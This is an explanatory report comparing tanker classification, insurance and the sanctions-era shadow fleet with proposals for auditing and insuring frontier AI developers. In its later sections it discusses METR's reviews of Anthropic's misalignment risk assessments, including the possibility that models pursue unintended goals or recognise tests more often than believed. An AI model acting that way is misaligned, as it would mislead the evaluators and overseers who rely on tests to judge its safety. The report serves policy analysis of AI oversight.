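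Under the earlier international rules, a large single-hull tanker had to meet the double-hull standard when it was 25 years old, or 30 if it had segregated ballast tanks, which never carry oil. Tanks like the *Erika*'s No. 2 pair could therefore allow an old ship to trade for longer, even though they rust faster than cargo tanks.

Double hulls don't prevent corrosion either. The space between the two layers normally holds ballast water, so double-hulled tankers have more of the kind of tank that rusted in the *Erika*. The Commission warned in 2000 that the coatings in those spaces would need close monitoring as the ships aged. The classification societies are still mainly responsible for that monitoring.

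## Safety results, and the ships that left the system

Tankers spill far less oil today than they did in the mid-1970s, when shipyards built the *Erika* and the *Prestige*. In the 1970s tankers spilled an average of more than 300,000 tonnes a year, according to Seatrade Maritime. The main record of tanker spills comes from ITOPF, which tanker owners set up in 1968 after the *Torrey Canyon* spill. The table gives yearly averages since 1990 for spills of at least 7 tonnes, calculated from its *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025*.

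| Period | Spills a year | Tonnes spilled a year | Share of the oil from the ten largest spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 35.8 | 113,400 | 73% |
| 2000s | 18.1 | 19,600 | 75% |
| 2010s | 6.3 | 16,400 | 91% |
| 2020–2025 | 7.2 | 7,000 | 85% |

Seaborne oil trade shrank in the early 1980s, which probably explains some of that decade's fall in spills. Trade has grown since the mid-1980s while spills have kept falling, so the amount spilled per tonne carried has dropped even faster than the figures in the table.

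Progress has stalled recently. Tankers had 43 spills between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 38 expected at the rate of the 2010s, a difference small enough to be chance. The tonnage figures depend heavily on single ships. The *Sanchi* lost 113,000 tonnes off Shanghai in 2018, about 70 per cent of the decade's total. Without it, the average for the 2010s would have been about 5,100 tonnes a year, less than the present decade's 7,000. Tankers spilled about 4,000 tonnes in 2025, down from 10,000 in 2024, according to ITOPF (2026).

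Ships of all kinds are also lost less often. The world lost more than 200 a year in the 1990s, according to Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2025* (2025). Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) reports 555 total losses of ships over 100 gross tons from 2016 to 2020, and 350 from 2021 to 2025. It reports only 43 for 2025, but the newest figure is the least reliable. The 2025 edition put losses for 2024 at 27, and the 2026 edition put them at 79, after the data supplier had changed its methods and added new sources.

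### How much credit class and insurance deserve

Double hulls and the class reforms that followed the *Erika* came too late to explain the first part of the decline. The amount of oil spilled each year fell by about two thirds between the 1970s and the 1990s, but only about a fifth of the world's tankers had double hulls at the start of 2000. Double hulls probably mattered more afterwards, since the number of spills fell by two thirds between the 2000s and the 2010s, as owners retired the last single-hull tankers.

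One study, *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011), tries to isolate the effect of double hulls. Using American accident data, it estimates that a double hull reduced the oil spilled in an accident by an average of 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for tank barges. These figures cover only the oil that escapes once an accident has happened, and a double hull does little to prevent the accident itself.

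The effects of the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 are harder to separate, because it both raised owners' liability and required double hulls. Comparing American waters with the rest of the world would not separate them either, since many tankers trade in both. The best evidence on port inspections is still Knapp's, which showed an effect only on very serious accidents.

Oil companies also influence tanker safety through their own inspections. They share the reports through a programme called SIRE, which they replaced with a new version in September 2024, according to IIMS's *OCIMF Annual Report 2025*. A failed inspection makes the sea safer if the owner repairs or scraps the tanker, but not if the owner finds a less careful customer.

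Scrapping old ships should improve safety, but the statistic usually cited for this is weaker evidence than it seems. Allianz reports that ships over 20 years old account for more than half of all safety incidents. It also puts the average age of the world fleet at 23 years, so these ships may make up about half of the fleet.

Classification societies can take only limited credit for preventing spills, because most spills of 7 tonnes or more since 1970 followed collisions and groundings, and class rules don't cover how well a crew navigates. A surveyor can still prevent some of these accidents by finding a faulty engine or steering gear. Allianz attributes only 25 of the 905 ship losses from 2016 to 2025 to hull damage, but it lists another 368 simply as foundered, and some of those ships may have had corroded hulls.

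Allianz credits regulation, better design and technology, and risk management for the improvement, but doesn't estimate their separate effects. Those effects may not be fully separable, since class surveyors inspect double hulls and port states rely partly on class to target their inspections. Class and insurance very likely helped, but we can't tell how much from the falling totals.

### Iran in 2012

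A sudden loss of insurance is better evidence of how much the oil trade depends on it. On 1 July 2012 the European Union banned its companies from insuring or reinsuring tankers that carried Iranian crude. The International Group's clubs covered most of the world's tankers, and most of the clubs were based in the EU or depended on reinsurance from there. Even a Japanese tanker carrying Iranian crude to a Japanese refinery therefore lost its usual cover.

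Iran's exports of crude and similar light oil fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012. The insurance ban was only one reason. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil, which could account for around half of the fall, and the United States was pressuring the banks that handled payments.

The reactions of buyers outside Europe are more revealing. Japan and South Korea still wanted Iranian oil, but neither would let tankers bring it without some form of cover. Japan's parliament passed a law under which the government would guarantee up to $7.6 billion for each tanker carrying Iranian oil. South Korea stopped importing it for about two months, then resumed when Iran agreed to deliver the oil in its own tankers with its own insurance.

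They also showed that a government can get round the ban by replacing the clubs with its own guarantee, or by accepting an insurer that the clubs' usual customers would not.

### Tankers outside the system

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave shipowners a much stronger reason to leave. The G7 countries and the EU allowed their insurers to cover Russian crude bound for other countries only if it sold below a price cap. Anyone who wanted to carry crude sold at a higher price needed ships and insurers beyond those governments' reach. Iran and Venezuela already used such tankers, which people in the industry call the "shadow fleet".

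S&P Global counted 591 shadow tankers in April 2024 and 940 in May 2025, and found that 60 per cent of the 940 were at least 20 years old. *Shadow fleet expands to maintain sanctioned oil flows* (Lin, 2025) reports that there were 978 by September 2025, with about 18.5 per cent of the world's tanker capacity.

The share of ships without P&I insurance rose from 60 to 82 per cent between the first two counts, from about 355 ships to about 770. Some of these ships may have insurance that outsiders cannot trace. KSE Institute (2025), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, searched 42 public databases and could identify the P&I insurer of only 63.5 per cent of the world's roughly 14,000 tankers, most of which are small and have nothing to do with sanctions.

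Counts also vary with the definition. KSE Institute's *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) lists 862 shadow ships that have carried Russian oil since the start of 2023, and 583 of them have been sanctioned by at least one Western government. KSE Institute defines a shadow tanker partly by its lack of International Group cover, so the figures can't show how common that lack is.

Some shadow tankers do have a known insurer. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 33 of the roughly 140 that carried Russian oil in February 2026 had cover from one of five Russian companies. A coastal state may struggle to collect from these companies, because sanctions can make it illegal to accept their money without a licence.

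Other policies are worthless. Shadow tankers had sailed with certificates from Ro Marine before Norway's financial regulator ordered the company to stop issuing marine insurance because it had no licence. A port official already knows that an International Group club exists, may sell insurance and could pay for a large spill, but has to check all three for an unfamiliar company.

Many tankers have also lost their class because of sanctions. The Indian Register of Shipping, an IACS member, has removed 235 ships totaling about 13 million gross tons since 2023, most of them oil tankers, according to MarineLink's *India's Ship Certifier Cancels Certification for More Than 200 Vessels Amidst Sanctions* (2026). The society's chairman said it no longer takes any ship under American, European or British sanctions.

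The society dropped these owners for a reason unrelated to the condition of their ships; they did not leave to avoid inspection. They now have to get their ships classed elsewhere. Russia's own society is still available to them because IACS expelled it in March 2022, and so are dozens of small societies outside the association. Some of those, such as the Union Bureau of Shipping, have very poor detention records. A sanctioned owner may have little choice but to use such a society, which has little reason to be strict with a customer that better societies have refused.

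### The Caroline Bezengi

The tanker *Caroline Bezengi*, built in 2001 and able to carry about 159,000 tonnes, left the mainstream system in stages. The table draws on the Black Sea Institute of Strategic Studies' *CAROLINE BEZENGI* (2026) and on OpenSanctions, a public database. OpenSanctions also lists Panama among the ship's past flags.

| Period | Name | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2020 | *SCF Altai*, then *Aurora Borealis* | Liberia |
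| January 2021 to February 2023 | *Amoroza* | Cyprus |
| March 2023 | *Amoroza* | Liberia |
| April 2023 to October 2025 | *Caroline Bezengi* | Palau |
| From November 2025 | *Caroline Bezengi* | Cameroon |

In April 2023 the ship changed its name, flag, owner and manager within a few weeks. No government had yet sanctioned it, but the price cap was in force, and the ship later made several voyages from Russian ports to India. The first sanctions against it date from 24 October 2025. It was under Cameroon's flag by the start of November, and on 11 November it passed to a new registered owner in Shanghai.

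Sanctions on the ship therefore explain the changes of late 2025 but not those of 2023, when the owner seems to have chosen a profitable trade that mainstream insurers could not fully serve. Neither record lists the ship's classification societies, so it is unclear from them whether any of these changes also helped the ship avoid a strict survey.

In May 2026 the tanker loaded about 800,000 barrels of crude at Novorossiysk for India. On 8 June, off Yemen, an explosion flooded its engine room. The crew abandoned ship three days later, and on 30 June the tanker ran aground on an island off Oman, according to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026). Reuters' *Oman Says Massive Oil Spill from Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) reports that the slick covered about 390 square kilometres by 10 August.

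Security sources and Greenpeace suspect a mine caused the explosion, although nobody has confirmed it, so the explosion is not evidence of poor maintenance. If the explosion was an act of war, ITOPF will leave the spill out of its statistics. The cargo weighed roughly 109,000 tonnes, more than twice what all tankers spilled from 2020 to 2025, so even a partial loss could be one of the decade's largest spills.

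The aftermath of the grounding is better evidence about insurance. MarineLink's *Crude Oil Spills From Shadow Fleet Tanker Off Oman* (2026) reports that the listed owner could not be reached. *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (Sellers, 2026) reports that six weeks after the grounding, no insurer had paid for a clean-up and Oman was bearing most of the cost.

Three days later an insurer did appear. AlfaStrakhovanie, a Russian company under EU and British sanctions, was reportedly funding the response (Sellers, 2026, *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage*). The salvors needed sanctions waivers before they could handle its money. By then seven of the ship's twelve cargo tanks were reportedly leaking. A mainstream tanker would have had a P&I club that Oman could contact on the first day. Oman might still have had to argue over who should pay, because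 the oil pollution treaty makes an exception for acts of war.

### What coastal states have done

A coastal state has limited power over a foreign tanker that passes without calling at its ports. A ship that falsely claims a flag is easier to stop, because no country's registration protects it. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization had identified 587 such ships of all kinds by December 2026.

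European governments used this opening in the first half of 2026 to board and detain about 13 tankers in European and British waters, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* (Morgan, 2026) describes one raid in which Royal Marines slid down ropes from helicopters onto a tanker in the English Channel. BlackSeaNews reports that Cameroon struck 39 ships off its register under European pressure. The number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026.

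Many of the ships have since registered under a genuine flag. The Russian flag's share of shadow tanker traffic rose from 3 per cent in May 2025 to 21 per cent in February 2026. Of the 82 Russian-flagged tankers carrying Russian oil in early 2026, 22 per cent had previously used a false flag, according to KSE Institute (2026). The new registration makes a tanker harder to board, but it doesn't strengthen its hull or make its insurer more likely to pay claims.

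### Why the ships can keep trading

Sanctions created the shadow fleet's trade, then cut many of the ships off from insurers, repair services and classification societies that might have kept them safe. The fleet is therefore a poor example of owners leaving the system to avoid strict surveyors. Lin reports in *Governments should address shadow fleet's safety issues in sanction rules* that speakers at an industry panel called the safety problems a "side effect" of sanctions.

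The spill figures also don't show that ships soon become dangerous after leaving the system. The number of spills has hardly changed while the fleet has grown to almost a fifth of tanker capacity. But any harm may take longer to appear, because corrosion takes years and a tanker that passed a special survey in early 2023 and then left its society would not be due for another until 2028. ITOPF also gets some of its information from owners and insurers, and those in this trade have good reasons not to report spills.

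The shadow fleet is better evidence about what makes a certificate effective. An insurer's refusal stops a ship only if its customers and ports insist on cover from that insurer or one equally good. In February 2026 China and India received 78 per cent of the crude that shadow tankers carried from Russia. As long as their refineries and ports accept these ships, an owner can lose both an IACS certificate and International Group cover and stay in business. In 2012 Iran's customers mostly insisted on cover, and the few alternatives to the clubs came from governments. Russia's customers can now choose among hundreds of tankers that operate without club cover.

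In September 2026 the Consultative Shipping Group, an association of maritime nations, described uninsured fleets as a lasting feature of shipping (Rosanes, 2026, *Shipping's two-tier system is now a structural risk, nations warn*). American officials have discussed bringing some of these ships back into the system (Morizur, 2026, *Can a US-Approved Sale Clean a Shadow Fleet Tanker?*). A classification society that readmitted one would have to assess a hull whose recent survey records might be missing or unreliable.

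Using insurance as a sanction can also weaken it as a safety check. Each ban gives owners and buyers a reason to build up alternatives, and an owner who only wants to avoid repairs can then use them. The EU has considered banning its companies from providing any maritime services for Russian oil, but Greece and Malta resisted an immediate ban. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* says they probably feared that the business would move to companies outside the EU while the oil kept flowing.

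## How AI developers are certified and insured today

An AI developer in the United States does not need a safety certificate to release a model or to insure its business. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, a few insurers ask about safety before they offer cover, and some states have passed laws on AI auditors, but these developments are largely unconnected. A bad assessment of an AI developer rarely has any automatic effect on its cover, whereas a shipowner whose ship loses class can lose the ship's insurance too.

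### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

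In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

The evaluators resemble bank examiners more in their access than in how they are appointed. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could presumably replace them, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner.

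An evaluator chosen by the developer can still be critical. In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing unintended goals was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. An insurer can read this conclusion but can't check the examples that led to it, because Anthropic left them out of the public version.

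Anthropic has asked for a law that would make such reviews compulsory. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the framework Anthropic proposed in June. Developers of advanced models would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. The developer would apparently still choose the evaluator.

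### A proposal for graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more complete system. Auditors would examine a developer's security, decision-making and internal use of AI as well as its released models. Each audit would have one of four "AI Assurance Levels", showing how far readers can trust its conclusions.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most capable. At level 2, the auditor needs more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company's risks more broadly. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

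Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at level 4. For now, an AI audit depends partly on the developer's honesty, much as a class survey depends on the owner to report damage.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. To discourage developers from seeking out lenient auditors, they propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies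 they audit.

Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from such a system. Two others work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. This is especially relevant to the recommendation that governments require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that want public contracts.

### Insurers and the AI exclusions

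Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. People in the industry call this "silent" cover, because the insurer may have to pay for harm caused by AI without having charged for the risk.

Many American insurers now want the option to exclude AI from their coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

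Approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. CSIS expects the effect to appear as companies renew their policies. Some of the exclusions are very broad. Afroze quotes one from the insurer W.R. Berkley that excludes claims over the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI from several kinds of professional and management cover.

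CSIS explains the retreat with nine criteria that insurers have long used to judge whether they can insure a risk. Generative AI clearly fails three of them: the largest possible loss is too great, insurers don't know how often losses will happen, and they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

A defect in one provider's model could also lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. AIUC, which led the report, has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers also contributed.

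Some insurers offer explicit AI cover. CFC added it to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. Beazley's underwriters ask about a customer's AI governance before offering cover. But CSIS found that specialised products cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The largest developers need far more cover than that. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds. CSIS adds that Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

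AIUC's policies come closest to the link between class and insurance in shipping. The company has a safety standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and ties its insurance to audits against that standard. It therefore has reason to make the standard strict enough to prevent claims but easy enough to attract customers.

Trout and colleagues want other insurers to use safety standards in a similar way. Underwriters would consider which standards a customer had passed, and reinsurers might encourage them to make some standards a condition of cover. The report predicts that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on standards, incident data and models of large losses. In the meantime, it suggests that insurers exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those caused by a failure at the company supplying the model.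 A business could then be insured against its own misuse of a model but not against a defect that affected all the model's users.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated. Their view has some historical support. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses, and that cyber insurance grew while the data were still accumulating. These examples are more reassuring about ordinary AI losses than about a catastrophe larger than the insurers' capital. Cyber insurance also took roughly twenty years to mature.

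### What governments have done

None of the government measures adopted in 2026 makes insurance depend on certification. Two states let an audit or verification count as evidence in some lawsuits.

| Government | Position in early December 2026 | Must a developer have an audit? | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Law signed in September | No | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm |
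| Connecticut | Pilot due to start in July 2027 | No | Verification can be evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Virginia | Study | No | None |
| White House | Voluntary agreement with six companies | The companies have agreed to hire auditors | None |

California's legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026, and the governor signed it on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. A companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

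Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers much more legal protection. Certification was at first a defence against claims for injury or property damage, according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later draft reduced this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law contains neither provision. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

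That wording mentions that the audit was performed but not what it found. A court may well give little weight to an audit that found serious problems. An insurer could charge audited developers less if it expected them to win more cases, but the law does not require it to.

The assessed company may pay the verification organisation at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A developer must therefore pay even for an unfavourable report, but the rule doesn't stop it from hiring a different organisation the next year.

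Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) specifies in more detail when developers can use verification as evidence. It allows up to five verification organisations to take part in a pilot that ends in June 2030. Evidence of verification is admissible only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the risks the organisation checked. A developer can't use this evidence to defend against state enforcement, or if the developer acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction.

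The state can remove a verifier if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. These details come from the original act. On 2 June the governor signed a second act, which replaced the pilot's terms with "substantially similar provisions", according to a legislative summary (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

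Virginia's General Assembly has only commissioned a study of the feasibility, cost and effects of a framework for verification organisations, including whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist.

The White House agreement rests on voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

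The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would report to federal overseers. It had not become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Hadfield's private regulators and CSIS's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act resembles an older proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, which she and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the level of safety it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would hold them to its safety goals.

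Supporters argue that officials know less about AI than the developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. A private regulator could hire specialists and change its tests quickly.

But the government would still need to know whether a private regulator was doing its job. Weil argues that an agency able to second-guess a regulator's technical judgements could do much of the regulating itself. His objection is weaker for common harms, because an agency could compare how many people each regulator's clients had injured even if it didn't understand every test. That comparison would come too late for a rare catastrophe.

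CSIS also wants governments to license independent verification organisations, mainly so that insurers can see what they are insuring. A verifier could confirm which models a company used and whether its safeguards worked, and the insurer could set its terms based on the findings. It also wants governments to speed up work on standards precise enough for verifiers to audit against.

Verification would address only one of the three criteria that generative AI fails. For the other two, CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, which would help insurers estimate how often losses occur, and a federal backstop for losses too large for the private market. Congress would model the backstop on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on compensation for nuclear accidents. CSIS also wants state insurance regulators to convene a working group before the current exclusions become standard.

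### Weil's case for insurers as verifiers

Weil, a law professor, would give the verifier's job to insurers. A verification organisation that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. He compares such organisations to credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis competed for fees from the companies whose securities they rated. If certification also protects the developer from lawsuits, the developer has a reason to do only what the certificate requires.

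Defenders of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and now charges the manufacturers. Weil replies that the company built its reputation while working for fire insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today because their customers want the products they use to be safe. An AI system can harm people who never bought or used it, so customers put less pressure on its developer to make it safe.

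Under Weil's proposal, frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess the developers using their own specialists or an outside evaluation firm. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the customer if it charged too much.

A policy would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights for anyone to download, would make the insurer reassess the risk. Developers that were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would encourage them to share information.

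The proposal is weakest on the largest harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year and halves that chance would prevent an average of $250 million in damage each year. It would save the developer an average of only $10 million a year, because the developer can't lose more than it owns.

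Compulsory insurance increases the saving if the premium reflects the risk. But the measure would pay for itself only if the developer's assets and insurance cover together reached $200 billion, and every AI policy on the market falls far short of that amount.

Weil accepts that private insurers can't cover such losses. He wants them to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, while the government keeps direct oversight of extreme risks. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, and courts could award punitive damages after a near miss. He argues that the precautions insurers would demand anyway, such as better security and closer monitoring, would also make a catastrophe less likely. In the example, though, ordinary claims would have to justify most of the measure's cost.

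### Trout's mutual for catastrophes

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that compulsory insurance cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout works at AIUC, which could benefit from a requirement to buy AI insurance, although he states that the company did not fund the paper.

Insurance can make a company less careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing improve safety more than the cover weakens it. Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect".

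He expects the effect to be small for routine product failures, because a company that sells faulty products already loses customers. He sees more potential for an effect on catastrophes that harm outsiders. Developers may be unable to pay for them, may neglect safety research because competitors would share its benefits, and may be too optimistic about their own systems.

Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement with high limits over a broad one that developers could meet with modest policies. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers for catastrophic risks, preferably as a mutual that they owned. The law would bar a developer from using a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else. Otherwise a developer could meet the requirement without transferring any risk to an outsider.

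With only one insurer, a developer couldn't switch to a more lenient one, and the insurer could concentrate scarce expertise. But the developers would own the insurer that was supposed to restrain them, and there would be too few of them to spread a huge loss very far. If four developers shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would still owe $25 billion. The 2026 report that Trout led for AIUC again raises the idea of a developers' mutual, alongside catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

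### Afroze's pools for AI users and suppliers

Afroze proposes mutual pools modelled on P&I clubs to cover more ordinary harms than Trout's mutual would. The first three pools would cover financial services, healthcare and human resources. Each pool would include both companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them.

Membership would be compulsory above a certain size, so that safer companies couldn't stay out and leave the pool with the worst risks. Afroze's examples of who would have to join are an organisation that makes more than 10,000 employment decisions a year with AI and a supplier whose systems process more than 100,000 credit applications.

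A published formula would set members' contributions according to how widely they used AI and their safety practices. A member that arranged outside audits and continuous monitoring could pay less, and the pool could suspend one that fell short. Certification would therefore affect both the price of cover and access to it.

People harmed by a member's system would claim directly from the pool, without proving who was at fault. The pool would pay them, then try to recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the harm.

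Each pool might pay the first $50 million of any claim made on it, and all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million. Reinsurance would cover anything above that. If a healthcare AI system caused $300 million in damage and there were three pools sharing equally, the healthcare pool would pay about $133 million and the other two about $83 million each.

The plan would need new legislation, including protection from competition law, because rival companies would be agreeing on contributions and safety standards. The three proposed sectors also leave a gap. If a developer's model helped someone attack a power grid, the developer might not have caused the harm through any of those sectors, so the victims might have no pool to claim from.

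## Which parts of the shipping arrangement would work for AI

A class certificate is useful to an insurer because a surveyor can measure a ship against a limit, can refuse an owner without going out of business, and can expect ports to notice if the ship sails without class. An AI certificate would need similar conditions, some of which are much further from being met than others.

### Measuring a model

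Surveyors agree on how to measure a steel plate and, within one society's rules, on the minimum acceptable thickness. AI evaluators have no such limit for judging whether a model might pursue goals its developer did not intend, which is the question that matters most to a catastrophe insurer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a chain of claims, with grades such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", to argue that this "misalignment" is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic published the document on 14 August and raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

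In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted that rating mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They were not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. A surveyor could similarly pass a ship that sails only in sheltered water without knowing how strong its hull is. That verdict would no longer be reassuring once the ship went out to sea, and the same is true of the AI rating once the models become more capable.

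The review was also much less thorough than a ship survey. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, like a surveyor who reads the owner's inspection report without boarding the ship. The terms predated METR's employee-like access, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

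Closer access has not settled the disagreements. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was low, but thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. In May, an earlier review (METR, 2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

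According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Ship surveyors who disagree about a hull plate can measure it again, but METR and Anthropic could look at the same evidence and still not know whether a model had passed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic also sets that threshold itself, and its report lists a change to it since the previous edition, whereas in shipping the classification society decides how much corrosion is acceptable.

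Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as developers scale them up. Ship surveyors don't face these difficulties, because a steel plate has the same thickness whether or not a surveyor is there, and it corrodes over years. Anthropic's report covered the period to 15 July, METR's first review of it came out 97 days later, and Anthropic has since released a newer model, Opus 5.

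Brundage and colleagues would choose each type of check according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review again after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Class surveys already follow the first two patterns, but continuous monitoring would be new.

Research doesn't offer a settled method to borrow either. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) searched 4,259 documents for audits that considered how an AI model works with the software and people around it, and found 58. Nearly two thirds of those proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals took more than 28 forms. In aerospace, outside auditors follow a set standard and test the whole system when the requirement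 concerns the whole system. The search ended in November 2024, so it misses recent work inside the large developers, but METR's difficulties suggest the gap remains.

Some safeguards are much easier to check. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. An inspector with access to the logs could have checked whether the filters were on, and would probably have found the gap sooner. A certificate limited to checks like this would be feasible now, though it would be narrow, as ship classification is. Insurers might mistake it for proof that the model itself was safe.

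### A certifier with four clients

If a classification society has 10,000 ships that pay equal fees, losing one costs it a ten-thousandth of its income. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A certifier that earned equal fees from those four companies would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Such a certifier could hardly comply with a rule like the European one against depending on a single client.

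The certifier could also audit the thousands of businesses that use AI, so that developers supplied only a small part of its income. But checking how a bank uses a chatbot requires different skills from checking how a developer trains a frontier model. The specialists who audited developers would still depend on a handful of clients, much like a classification society's local office in a port with few shipowners.

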